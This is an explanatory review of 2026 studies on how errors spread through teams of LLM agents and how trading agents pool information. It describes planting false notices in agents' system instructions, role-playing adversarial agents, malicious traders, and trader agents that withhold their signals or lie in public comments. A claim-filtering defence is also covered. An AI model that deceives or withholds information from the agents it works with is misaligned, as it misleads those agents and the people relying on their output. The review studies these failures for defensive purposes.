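Agents at work usually have jobs, such as planning, coding and reviewing, so a reviewer might catch a false claim. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested this in teams of three or four agents built with six widely used software frameworks. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about where a data source had moved, then recorded which agents repeated the notice or relied on it.

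In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

The researchers had put the notice in the agent's system instructions, the text that tells an agent what its job is. Agents are supposed to trust these instructions, so the first agent had good reason to believe the notice. When the researchers instead sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it usually failed to spread, affecting under 12% of final outputs in nearly every combination of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematical problems, at 47%. An error is evidently much more dangerous when it comes from a source the agent isn't expected to question.

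The position of that agent matters too. Two of the frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, have a manager that directs several workers.

| Framework | Error given to the manager | Error given to a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% adopted it | 15.9% adopted it |
| LangGraph | 100% adopted it | 9.7% adopted it |

One worker is 25% of a team of four. Both figures in the last column are below 25%, so the worker itself may often have ignored the notice, and the manager wasn't necessarily filtering out the error.

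Xie and colleagues also tried correcting the error at different stages. By the second step, the error had affected one round, and by the sixth, it had affected 3.9. They call this growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia", but the figures only show that a later correction leaves more affected work to fix, not that agents became less willing to accept it.

### A threshold for spreading

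The same researchers use an epidemic model to describe how an error spreads. An agent that reads a peer with the error has some chance of catching it, and an agent with the error has some chance of dropping it in each round. If the chance of catching it from each affected peer is 37%, an agent that reads three such peers has a 75% chance of adopting the error (1 − 0.63³ ≈ 0.75).

When few agents have the error, it tends to grow if

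chance of catching it × spectral radius > chance of dropping it

The spectral radius of a network measures how strongly the network can amplify what passes around it. For five agents, it is 4 if everyone reads everyone, 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a manager, and 0 if messages pass one way down a chain. An error tends to grow if the chance of adopting it, multiplied by the spectral radius, exceeds the chance of dropping it. If those chances are 30% and 70%, the product is 1.2 in the first network, where the error would tend to grow, and 0.6 in the second, where it would tend to die out.

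The condition poorly predicts whether an error will spread through a chain. No agent in a chain gets its own error back, so the spectral radius is 0 and the condition is never met. But an error from the first agent can still reach every agent after it. When the researchers passed a meaningless codeword through chains of five agents, 92% of the agents had repeated it by the end.

### Do more connections help or hurt?

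More connections let an error spread faster, but they also let agents read more correct answers. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents judged whether 448 claims that Snopes had fact-checked were true. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence score, and read those of two to six other agents.

In most versions, a formula chosen by the researchers combined the answers, with a fixed weight on the agent's own. These versions say little about how far language models choose to move. In one version without the formula, the models had to decide from their neighbours' messages:

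| Model | Accuracy with two neighbours | Accuracy with six | Rounds to agree with two | Rounds to agree with six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 74% | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 76% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70% | 75% | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Groups with more connections between agents agreed faster and, if anything, more accurately, though the gains in accuracy may be within the margins of error. Han and colleagues warn that dense networks also increase the risk that agents will agree confidently on a wrong answer. This risk can grow even if average accuracy rises, because a group that agrees sooner has less time to find its mistakes.

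The choice of agent matters more at the centre of a network than at its edge. Liu and colleagues gave 50 agents, two of which ran on a stronger model than the rest, a task in which neighbours had to choose different colours. Placing the two stronger agents at the best-connected points instead of the least-connected ones reduced the number of clashes by 10.6 on average. A hub spreads good judgement and outdated notices equally efficiently, so a team should be especially careful about which agent it puts there and what that agent has been told.

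### Blocking claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks messages before other agents can read them. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them, and either checks uncertain claims or labels them as unverified.

The filter kept planted false claims, including some worded to sound authoritative or urgent, out of the final output 89% to 94% of the time, depending on how strictly it checked uncertain claims. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the false claims were kept out 32% of the time. A version that detected false claims but didn't block them kept them out only 3% of the time.

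The strictest version used about four times as much text as self-review and could also consult a knowledge base the researchers had built. B's survey would be harder for a filter to check, because nobody yet knows how many tickets will arrive and nothing in the record contradicts 140.

### False memories after the conversation

An error can also stay in an agent's memory and reappear in a later conversation. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied this with ManBench, a set of 4,838 multiple-choice questions. They named the problem after the Mandela effect, in which many people wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

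The tested agent first answered alone. It then read a discussion in which every other agent supported the same wrong answer. In some versions, these agents had no particular roles. In others, one proposed the answer, another invented supporting details, a third stressed that everyone agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth raised doubts before giving in.

The tested agent answered again either immediately or later, when it had only a summary of the discussion. The table gives the share of its originally correct answers that became wrong.

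| Model | No roles, immediately | No roles, from a summary | With roles, immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 85% | 99% |

GPT-5 accepted the group's error during the conversation but mostly returned to the correct answer afterwards. Most other models also did better with a summary than with the full discussion, though they still kept many false beliefs. Llama3.1-8B did worse with the summary, perhaps because the group's conclusion was plainer there than in the discussion. Discussions in which the agents had roles persuaded most models more, which fits the finding that unverified credentials can increase conformity.

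The table leaves out the fourth combination, roles with a summary, because the published figures conflict. GPT-5 answered 17.6% of the questions wrongly alone and reportedly lost only 1.7% of its correct answers in this condition. That would put its error rate at 19% at most, but the paper gives 39.3%. The same check fails for ten of the 13 models.

Adding agents without roles made the group more persuasive until it had about seven members. When agents had roles, the group's persuasiveness peaked at six agents and then fell sharply. Xu and colleagues think it fell because larger groups looked suspiciously well coordinated. That would be encouraging, but the group's composition changed along with its size, so suspicion isn't the only possible explanation.

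Telling agents to start from their own knowledge and justify any change cut GPT-4o's losses from 46% to 18% when the other agents had no roles and it answered immediately. Training was riskier. After Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples of agents resisting false claims, it abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents were also right. Adding examples in which the group gave good advice reduced this to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims.

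ManBench tests one agent at a time against peers that all promote a falsehood, so it shows how a false belief can last in that agent, but not how it would spread to others. In a real channel, the agent would then post what it remembers, and its readers would take the post as a new report.

### Two cases with weaker evidence

Something similar seems to have happened in the AI Village, where agents spent over eight hours on a contact list that one of them had invented. Like the saboteur game, this was an observation rather than an experiment. There was no comparison group without the invented list, so the case can't show how much of the wasted time came from agents trusting each other and how much from failing to check.

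Krishnan built a simulated company whose agents stuck to a false account even after decisive evidence against it arrived. Unlike the people running the Village, he knew the truth. But he discarded other designs for the simulation, so his result shows that agents can do this, not how often they would.

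## Do agents combine information better when they trade?

Trading agents can combine their information when each needs only a simple inference from the price, but they often fail when the inference takes several steps. Galanis ran thousands of small markets among agents with private signals (*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, 2026). In the hardest markets, the typical final price was no better than a coin toss, and letting traders post comments didn't measurably improve accuracy. Galanis didn't test agents that could message but not trade, so the experiment doesn't show whether trading works better than messaging.

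### How a price carries information

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares whose value depends on what happens. For example, a Yes share might pay £1 if more than 120 tickets arrive next week, and a No share might pay £1 if they don't. If a Yes share costs 50p, an agent that puts the chance at 80% expects to gain by buying. Its purchase raises the price, and the other traders can infer that the buyer has probably seen evidence for yes. They combine this with their own signals and trade in turn. If they all reason well, the price ends up reflecting everybody's signals without anyone posting a message.

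In a market, agents trade instead of relaying free text, which they shorten and reword. Trading can also limit the effect of agents repeating another agent's estimate. Once B has moved the price to match its survey, C and D have no reason to trade, because they have only B's number. But if A then moves the price back, C and D may move it towards B's number again. Traders also can't tell from the price whether a buyer relied on a log, a survey or someone else's post.

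### The logarithmic market scoring rule

In Galanis's markets, agents trade with a program that always offers a price. The program uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in the 2000s. If traders hold Y Yes shares and N No shares, the rule's cost function is

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The price of a Yes share is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of them:

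price of Yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The prices of Yes and No always add up to £1. The liquidity parameter, b, determines how much money it takes to move them, as *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains. In Galanis's markets, b is 100.

Suppose that an agent wants to move the price of Yes from 0.50 to 0.80. The formulas give

shares = 100 × ln((0.80 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.20)) = 138.6

cost = 100 × ln(0.50 / 0.20) = £91.6

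If the answer is yes, the agent collects £138.6 and makes a profit of £47.0. If it is no, the agent loses the £91.6. An agent that puts the chance of yes at 80% therefore expects to make £19.3.

That agent should stop at 0.80, because every further share costs more than 80p but is worth only 80p to it. If it pushed the price to 0.95, its expected profit would fall to £5.3. A trader that cares only about its current trade does best by moving the price to its own probability, so other traders can read that probability from the price.

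The program pays for information by risking a loss. If the price starts at 0.50, it can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or £69.3. The traders' combined profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome, so they all compete for the same £69.3.

### Three traders and four kinds of market

Galanis had three agents trade on whether a company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on whether sales had passed a million in each of three countries. In each country, sales were equally likely to have passed a million or not. The agents started with £1,000 each and took turns in a fixed order, and each market lasted three, six or nine trades. The prompt included the probabilities, the rule linking sales to profits, which agents knew about which country, and how far various trades would move the price.

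In the three easier kinds of market, each trader knew about one country. In the hardest kind, each knew about the other two countries instead. Together, the traders always had enough information to be certain of the answer.

The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and used eight models, ranging from the small open-weight Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash. The last two columns of the table give two probabilities for the right answer, the one the last trader should state if it learned nothing from the others and the median final price.

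| Market | The answer is yes if | Countries that passed | Right answer | Last trader's own signals | Median market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two passed | all three | yes | 0.75 | nearly 1 |
| Medium | all three passed | 1 and 2 | no | 1 | nearly 1 |
| Hard | all three passed | all three | yes | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two passed | all three | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The medium market hardly tests inference. Trader 3 always trades last, and it knows that country 3 failed, which settles the answer.

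The easy market does require inference, but a trader can also reach the right price by buying too much. In one easy market that Galanis published as an example, trader 1 correctly put the chance of yes at 75%. It should have bought 110 shares, for an expected profit of £13. Instead, it bought 534, for an expected loss of £65 by its own estimate. This pushed the price to 0.995, which was almost exactly right, before either of the other traders had done anything. In its private note, trader 1 claimed that 0.995 was still below its belief.

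In the hard market, the median of 0.73 is far above the 0.25 that the last trader's own signal supports, so traders seem to have learned from each other. But the least capable teams drifted to a price of about 0.75 for Yes in both the hard and the very hard market, although the two markets had opposite answers. Galanis attributes their apparent success in the hard market to noisy trading.

### Learning from a price that doesn't move

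In the very hard market, trader 1 knows about countries 2 and 3, trader 2 about countries 1 and 3, and trader 3 about countries 1 and 2. All three countries passed, so each trader sees two passes. The answer is yes only if exactly two passed, so it depends on the country the trader can't see, and each trader starts with an estimate of 50%.

Trader 1 sets the price at 0.50. If countries 2 and 3 had both failed, it would have known the answer was no and set the price at 0, so everybody can infer that at least one of those countries passed.

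Trader 2 already knows that country 3 passed, so it learns nothing from this and also leaves the price at 0.50. If it had seen that country 3 failed, it would have inferred from trader 1's price that country 2 passed. Since it also knows about country 1, it would then have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. Because it didn't, country 3 must have passed.

Trader 3 knows that countries 1 and 2 passed, and it can now conclude that country 3 did too. The answer is no, and the trader should move the price to 0.

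To get there, trader 3 has to work out what trader 2 would have inferred from trader 1's price in a situation that didn't occur. The problem is a version of a well-known puzzle about children who can see each other's dirty faces but not their own. When Galanis asked the models about that puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market. People find such reasoning hard too. Galanis cites one estimate that 44% of people reason to a third level and 22% to a fourth.

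Trader 3 also has to trust the others' reasoning. If it doubts that trader 2 could have drawn the right inference, it can learn little from trader 2's price of 0.50 and may be right to leave the price alone. So the markets may have failed even though their last trader could solve the puzzle. To test whether trader 3 can solve it, an experimenter could script the first two trades and tell trader 3 that both traders reason perfectly.

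### Frontier models hedge

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three leading models of the time, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is right if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth, and confidently wrong if it was within 0.1 of the opposite answer.

| Market | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
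|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models did better in the three easier types of market. In the very hard markets, they were right no more often, but 66.0% of those markets ended within 0.1 of 0.50, up from 37.6% in January. A price of 0.50 is correct for a trader that uses only its own signals. A price near 0.50 avoids a confident mistake, but a reader learns nothing from it about the answer.

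Almost a fifth of the newer models' hard markets were still confidently wrong, possibly because a trader with a good signal can end up lowering the price. Before anyone sees a signal, the chance that all three countries passed is 12.5%. Trader 1's good signal doubles this to 25%, but the market opens at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, so trader 1 has to push the price down. A later trader that assumes the fall came from a bad signal will draw the wrong conclusion.

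### Why comments need not help

In about half of the markets, traders could post a public comment with each trade. Galanis predicted that this would make no difference, based on a theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky about "separable" securities. A market for these securities can't settle at an uninformative price, because at any such price some trader could have information that makes its estimate higher or lower than the price. That trader can profit by moving the price, and its trade reveals information to the others. If all the traders are rational, the price eventually reaches the truth whatever they say to each other.

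The security in the two-switch machine example is not separable. Both agents put the chance of a fault at 50% whatever they see, so a price of 0.50 would never move, but one honest comment about what an agent saw would reveal whether there was a fault. A market on the two switches would therefore be a better test of what messages can add to trading, but Galanis used only separable securities.

As predicted, comments had no significant effect on the market's error. Galanis measured this error as −ln(p), where p is the final probability of the right answer. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.50 and can reach 34.5 when p is close to 0. It averaged 5.2. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.6 or more between markets with and without comments, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The main test also averages over all four kinds of market, which could hide a benefit in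 the hardest one.

The result matches the prediction, but probably not for the reason the theorem gives. According to the theorem, comments are unnecessary because the price reaches the truth without them. In the harder markets it often didn't, so comments could have helped. If trader 1 in the very hard market had posted that countries 2 and 3 had passed, trader 2 would have known about all three countries and could have moved the price straight to 0, without anyone having to reason about a price that didn't move.

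### What traders keep to themselves

Traders often left their signals out of their comments. In the published example, trader 1 wrote that its "analysis" pointed to a higher chance than the market price did, but didn't mention that sales had passed a million in country 1. Traders' private notes to themselves averaged 83.5 words, compared with 40 for public comments. Length is a crude measure of withholding, since a private note may contain more arithmetic. Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash, one of the tested models, judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Traders withheld or lied more in all three harder markets than in the easy one.

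They had a reason to. In the very hard market, if the first two traders keep quiet and leave the price at 0.50, trader 3 can earn about £69 by moving it to 0. If trader 1 reveals its signals, trader 2 can take that profit instead.

But the traders didn't withhold information in a way that served their interests. After a trader's last turn, revealing its signal can't reduce its profit, but traders 1 and 2 were hardly more open on their last turns than on others. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and comments became more revealing in rounds 3, 6 and 9. This happened in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where trader 3 would trade again. Telling traders to maximise their profit over the whole market, rather than the current round, had no clear effect on what they revealed.

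It's also unclear how much of the withholding came from the profit motive, because agents in HiddenBench left out private facts even though they had nothing to gain by it. An experimenter could find out by paying all three traders equally for an accurate final price and comparing their comments with those of traders who keep their own profits.

In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders about the first wave's results, including the finding that comments didn't affect accuracy. The difference in length between private and public messages grew by about 15 words. Traders withheld information or lied more often, and the markets became no more accurate.

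*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that lets traders submit evidence alongside their probabilities. Such a market would convey some of the information that a price leaves out, but its payments would have to make it worthwhile to submit evidence honestly.

### Markets compared with debate

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared a market with a debate on the same questions. Ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B chose between a true answer and a common misconception. Some were honest, and the rest were told to work against the truth.

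| Honest agents out of ten | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, but worse when most were malicious. The market may have done better with mostly malicious agents partly because traders kept their winnings from one question to the next. A trader that is often wrong has less money to bet with, so it has less influence without anyone having to judge its reliability.

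A single agent was right 70.2% of the time. Begin and colleagues report 67.6% for a market of ten honest agents, but they give the same margin of error for the market with one malicious agent, so one of those entries may be a mistake. Either way, the market shows no clear gain over a single agent. Errors from copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 40 did no better than markets of five. Errors from pairs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, at which ten agents would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

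These agents had no private information, and the market could only average out their mistakes. So the comparison doesn't show whether debate or trading is better at bringing out facts that only one agent has.

### Stakes without trading

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a system in which each agent submits one prediction and one stake. The group's answer is the average of the predictions, weighted by the stakes. Once the outcome is known, each agent receives

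stake × (its score − a baseline from the others' scores − c × stake)

where c is a constant. The agent can't affect the baseline, so it does best by giving its true probability. Its best stake is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c. If c is 0.5, an agent that expects to score 0.2 more than the baseline should stake 0.2.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and forecasts, including some where agents had private information, trading performed as well as methods in which a central program learns how much weight to give each agent. Trading gives agents an incentive to report their probabilities honestly without requiring them to share their evidence.

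But agents submit their predictions without seeing anyone else's, so they can't learn from each other. In Galanis's hard market, every trader's own signal supports a 25% chance of yes, so any weighted average of their predictions is also 25%, even though the answer is yes. Stakes are also a poor measure of a weaker source's usefulness. An agent that expects others to do better should stake nothing, but in the ticket thread, B's less precise survey should still get a sixth of the weight.

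### When traders stay out

A price can't reflect an agent's information if the agent doesn't trade. Suppose a share costs 50p and a trader thinks it is worth 60p. The expected gain is 10p whether the market closes tomorrow or in five years, and over five years the trader could earn more by putting its money elsewhere.

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested language-model traders in markets lasting four days or two years, with and without interest on their positions. The traders had the same amount of information at both lengths, and Maresca knew the true probabilities. Without interest, the traders put 74.9% of their wealth into the short markets and 16.9% into the long ones. Interest raised the share in long markets to 61.6%.

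The longer wait had little effect on prices, adding a bias of only 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. A market can evidently stay accurate with much less money in it, but it might not if only the traders who stayed out knew an important fact. Maresca tested whether agents would take part but did not test whether they could infer each other's signals.

### Forecasting a price is a different task

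Other experiments with trading agents study bubbles, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The agents knew that the asset paid an average of 3 per period and that the interest rate was 5%, which made the asset worth 3/0.05, or 60. They had no private information to pool and couldn't communicate.

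The market price was

(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if every agent forecasts 60, but 98.1 if they all forecast 100, so a shared mistake nearly comes true. The agents were paid for predicting the price accurately, so one that kept forecasting 60 while the other five forecast 100 would miss by about 32 and earn nothing. In Galanis's markets, by contrast, shares paid out according to the true answer, whatever the other traders believed.

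Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models. Some settled on a price of 60, and others produced bubbles, which they defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Groups of different models sometimes stayed stable and sometimes produced bubbles under identical conditions. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prices also rose above the asset's value and then fell back, whether the traders all ran on one model or on a mix of models.

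More capable models didn't reliably prevent bubbles. When Saxena and colleagues put frontier models among agents that followed price trends, the frontier models began to follow trends too. This sometimes earned them higher profits, but it could also make prices more volatile.

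## How far can the results be trusted outside the simulation?

Thread experiments are good evidence that a particular message changed a particular agent's answer, but weaker evidence about how agents behave at work. In an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, 91.1% broke at least one of six rules of sound design, and several published results shrank when the auditors reran the experiments under better conditions. A few findings also appear among agents outside experiments, mainly that agents mistake agreement for evidence and that claims lose their caveats when retold.

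### What a simulation does well

In a simulated thread, the truth is known, the logs are complete, and researchers can rerun parts of the exchange, such as repeating C's turn without B's post. They can't do this with a human team, because the colleague in C's place would already have read B's post.

An experimenter can also ask a model the same question any number of times. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a model repeatedly fill a blank in a sentence, first alone and then after seeing other participants' words, and compares the two sets of answers. Asch had to compare his subjects with other people who had judged the lines alone.

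In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o the same hard science questions three times with its randomness set to the minimum, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers still differed. If C posts a different number after the experimenter deletes B's post, the change could therefore be due to chance, so the experimenter needs many runs with the post and many without it.

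Suppose those runs show that deleting the post lowers C's average forecast from 140 to 105. Then the post raised C's average forecast in that thread, with that model and prompt. The runs can't show whether C would copy B in a channel where it had other instructions.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is named after six requirements for simulations of social behaviour. It checks 576 studies against them, drawn from 350 papers dated December 2022 to May 2026. The table gives the share that met each requirement, with separate columns for the two groups of studies closest to thread experiments.

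| Requirement | Meaning | All studies | Conformity and peer influence | Group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | 85.4% | 76.5% | 90.9% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures from the researcher | 92.6% | 97.1% | 81.0% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a memory | 83.5% | 58.1% | 80.0% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% | 59.4% | 52.9% |
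| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment tests | 37.7% | 15.6% | 70.6% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36.1% | 17.6% | 47.6% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria. The true rates are probably lower than those in the table, because the auditors left out studies that didn't report enough to judge.

To test Unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six frontier models and asked what the experiment was about. The models were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve, but the two rounds used different papers, which may explain part of the increase. A model that can identify an experiment when asked also may not think of it, or act on it, while taking part.

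The six models also judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the expected result. This figure depends heavily on the judge, since GPT-5.6-Terra passed 28% of the studies and Gemini-3.7-Flash passed 73%. On a small sample, the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers, partly because the models objected to personality descriptions, which the humans accepted.

The auditors wanted to know whether simulations can stand in for human societies. They excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, and they write that their principles don't apply to studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Most thread experiments are of that kind, so their agents don't need personalities and their results don't need to be compared with human data. Leading prompts and experiments that the agents can recognise are still a problem, because they can change what an agent posts.

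### Five experiments run again

The auditors then reran five published experiments with changes that met their requirements.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Social balance | Agents had to infer from conversation who liked whom | Balanced groups, such as two friends with a common enemy, fell from 61% to 34% |
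| Telephone game | No instruction to be accurate | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Herding | Discussion instead of a stated count of peers' choices | Fewer agents switched to their peers' answer |
| Network growth | Agents met each other instead of reading friend counts | A few agents still gathered far more friends than the rest |

Four of the five results changed. The auditors chose experiments that had a leading prompt or a recognisable design, so the proportion may not hold for published results in general.

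In the telephone game, 15 GPT-3.5 agents passed on a text in turn, and the original prompt told them to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the messages lost their similarity to the original faster, and the loss didn't differ significantly from that in chains told to be as inaccurate as possible. This fits the earlier relay chains, where agents that had to keep everything lost much less than agents that passed on the important parts.

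But the original experiment is the better guide to a company's channel if the company tells its agents to relay messages accurately, so the version without that instruction isn't necessarily more realistic. The auditors also measured overall similarity of meaning, which may hardly change when a relay turns 140 into 104.

### Does herding survive a live discussion?

The original herding experiment gave a model a multiple-choice question and a count of how many other agents had chosen each option. In the rerun, GPT-4o mini instead talked with its peers for four turns and had to work out their views from what they wrote. It switched to their answer less often, and in some configurations the effect disappeared. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high with a count as with a discussion. For example, if 30% of agents switched after a discussion, about 40% would switch after reading a count.

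The auditors conclude that the original herding was probably an artefact. But their rerun also made the peers' views harder to see, and an agent that isn't sure what its peers think has less reason to follow them. A perfect reasoner might therefore also have switched less. In addition, the peers weren't fully live, because their prompts told them which answer to favour.

The herding rerun changed several things at once, so live discussion may not be what reduced the herding. In the social balance rerun, the auditors made their changes step by step, and live interaction alone hardly affected the result. The result fell when they gave the agents distinct profiles and concealed what the experiment was about.

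Two studies with live feedback still found that agents follow each other. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, all 13 models herded, even though each count came from earlier agents' choices, not the researchers. This setup meets the audit's own definition of interaction, which includes agents that influence each other through a shared environment.

The second study, *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026), let agents talk. It compared groups of three agents with 500 text chats between people. The task was to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Agents could bid for a turn to speak, change their answer or leave. The table shows how their answers changed when all three agents ran on the same model.

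| Group | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.1% | 27.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2% | 39.3% |

The Qwen agents abandoned right answers far more often than people did, while gpt-oss-20b did so less often. These figures count each answer as either right or wrong. When answers were scored card by card, the average member of every group improved. Tak and colleagues also found that agents' answers moved with their peers' answers more closely than people's did. The agents also settled on an answer sooner than people and were less likely to bring up a card that only they had chosen.

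Live feedback doesn't remove herding in general, and it's still unclear how much of the herding is a mistake. Hashemi's songs had no right answer, and Tak's agents all had the same information, so we can't compare an agent's move in either study with the one its evidence justified. To test whether discussion itself makes a difference, an experimenter could record a live discussion and show new agents either the messages or a count of the answers in them. Both groups would know what the peers had chosen, but only the first would see their reasons.

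### Changes that peers didn't cause

Some of what looks like peer influence is agents changing their answers because they were asked again. Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer exam questions, then studied the questions on which the agents disagreed. When each agent was asked to reconsider without seeing its peers' answers, 37% of the answers changed. When the agents did see their peers' answers, 47% changed, but over half of those changes came from agents that had also changed their answers without seeing any peers'. Of the agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 29% adopted a peer's answer.

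The wording of the second request also affects how often models change their answers. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. The rate varies greatly between models too. On the exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Repeating an answer can affect a model even if no peer is mentioned. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, six small models answered a question and then read the same wrong answer six times.

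| What the model read before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Naming six people made the wrong answer slightly less persuasive than naming nobody. Anyone comparing only the first and fourth rows would attribute a 47-point difference to peer influence. The models may have treated the unattributed lines as information from whoever wrote the prompt, which an agent usually has reason to trust. But every post in a channel has an author, so this result matters mostly for interpreting experiments.

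Extra computation can similarly make discussion look useful. Hao and colleagues took a majority vote of their five agents after a second round. The vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning, although the latter used 57% more text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that one agent with the same budget did at least as well as a team across three model families, unless it had trouble using its long prompt. According to *PACE* (2026), which reviews such comparisons, Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations and found that adding agents helped less as the single agent improved, and began to hurt once the single agent scored above about 45%.

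### Known experiments and leading prompts

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether naming an experiment changes its result. Five scripted peers gave a wrong answer to Asch's line task or to an invented version with strings of symbols. When the prompt described a routine group task, none of the three models conformed more than 1% of the time. When the prompt mentioned a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time on the line task and 39.2% on the invented one, while the two Llama models' conformity hardly changed.

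In its responses, gpt-oss-120B often gave the right length but then chose the group's answer. It may have been playing an Asch subject or taken the name as an instruction to conform.

Bose's results also limit what we can infer from the audit. The line task is the best-known conformity experiment, yet no model conformed on it until the prompt named the experiment. A model may therefore be able to recognise an experiment without reproducing its famous result, so a study that fails the Unawareness test isn't necessarily wrong.

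A single sentence about an agent's character can also have a large effect. Bose told some agents that they were warm and cooperative and valued group harmony. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the line task from 0.4% to 46.2% when the experiment was named. On the invented task, conformity rose only to 3.8%. The prompts in other studies also told agents what to do with their peers' views, as He and colleagues' prompt did in the discussions about Noah.

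### How the peers appear

Tak and colleagues found that when only one member of a group had the right answer, the outcome depended mainly on whether someone raised that answer again early in the discussion. Experiments in which a scripted objector posts a single letter may therefore underestimate what a lone dissenter could achieve.

Showing agents their peers' reasoning doesn't always improve their answers. In Hao's experiment, 487 agents kept their answer when they saw only their peers' answers but switched when they also saw the reasoning. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 went from right to wrong, and the other 175 went from one wrong answer to another. By contrast, requiring the tested agent itself to reason before answering halved conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

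The order of messages may also change the result. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong agent and two weak ones debated in turn. When the strong agent spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the final answer was more accurate. Hao and colleagues found that order had little effect on hard science questions, but their agents saw all their peers' answers at once. In a sequence, the first speaker can change the others' answers before they post them, which probably explains the difference. The ticket thread is a sequence, so A's log would have more influence if A always posted first.

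Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, but mixing models isn't a full control. Tak and colleagues found that mixed groups improved more on average but were worse at keeping their best member's answer. Both effects came from the greater variety of first answers. To learn whether mixed groups discuss better, a researcher would have to compare them with single-model groups whose first answers were equally varied.

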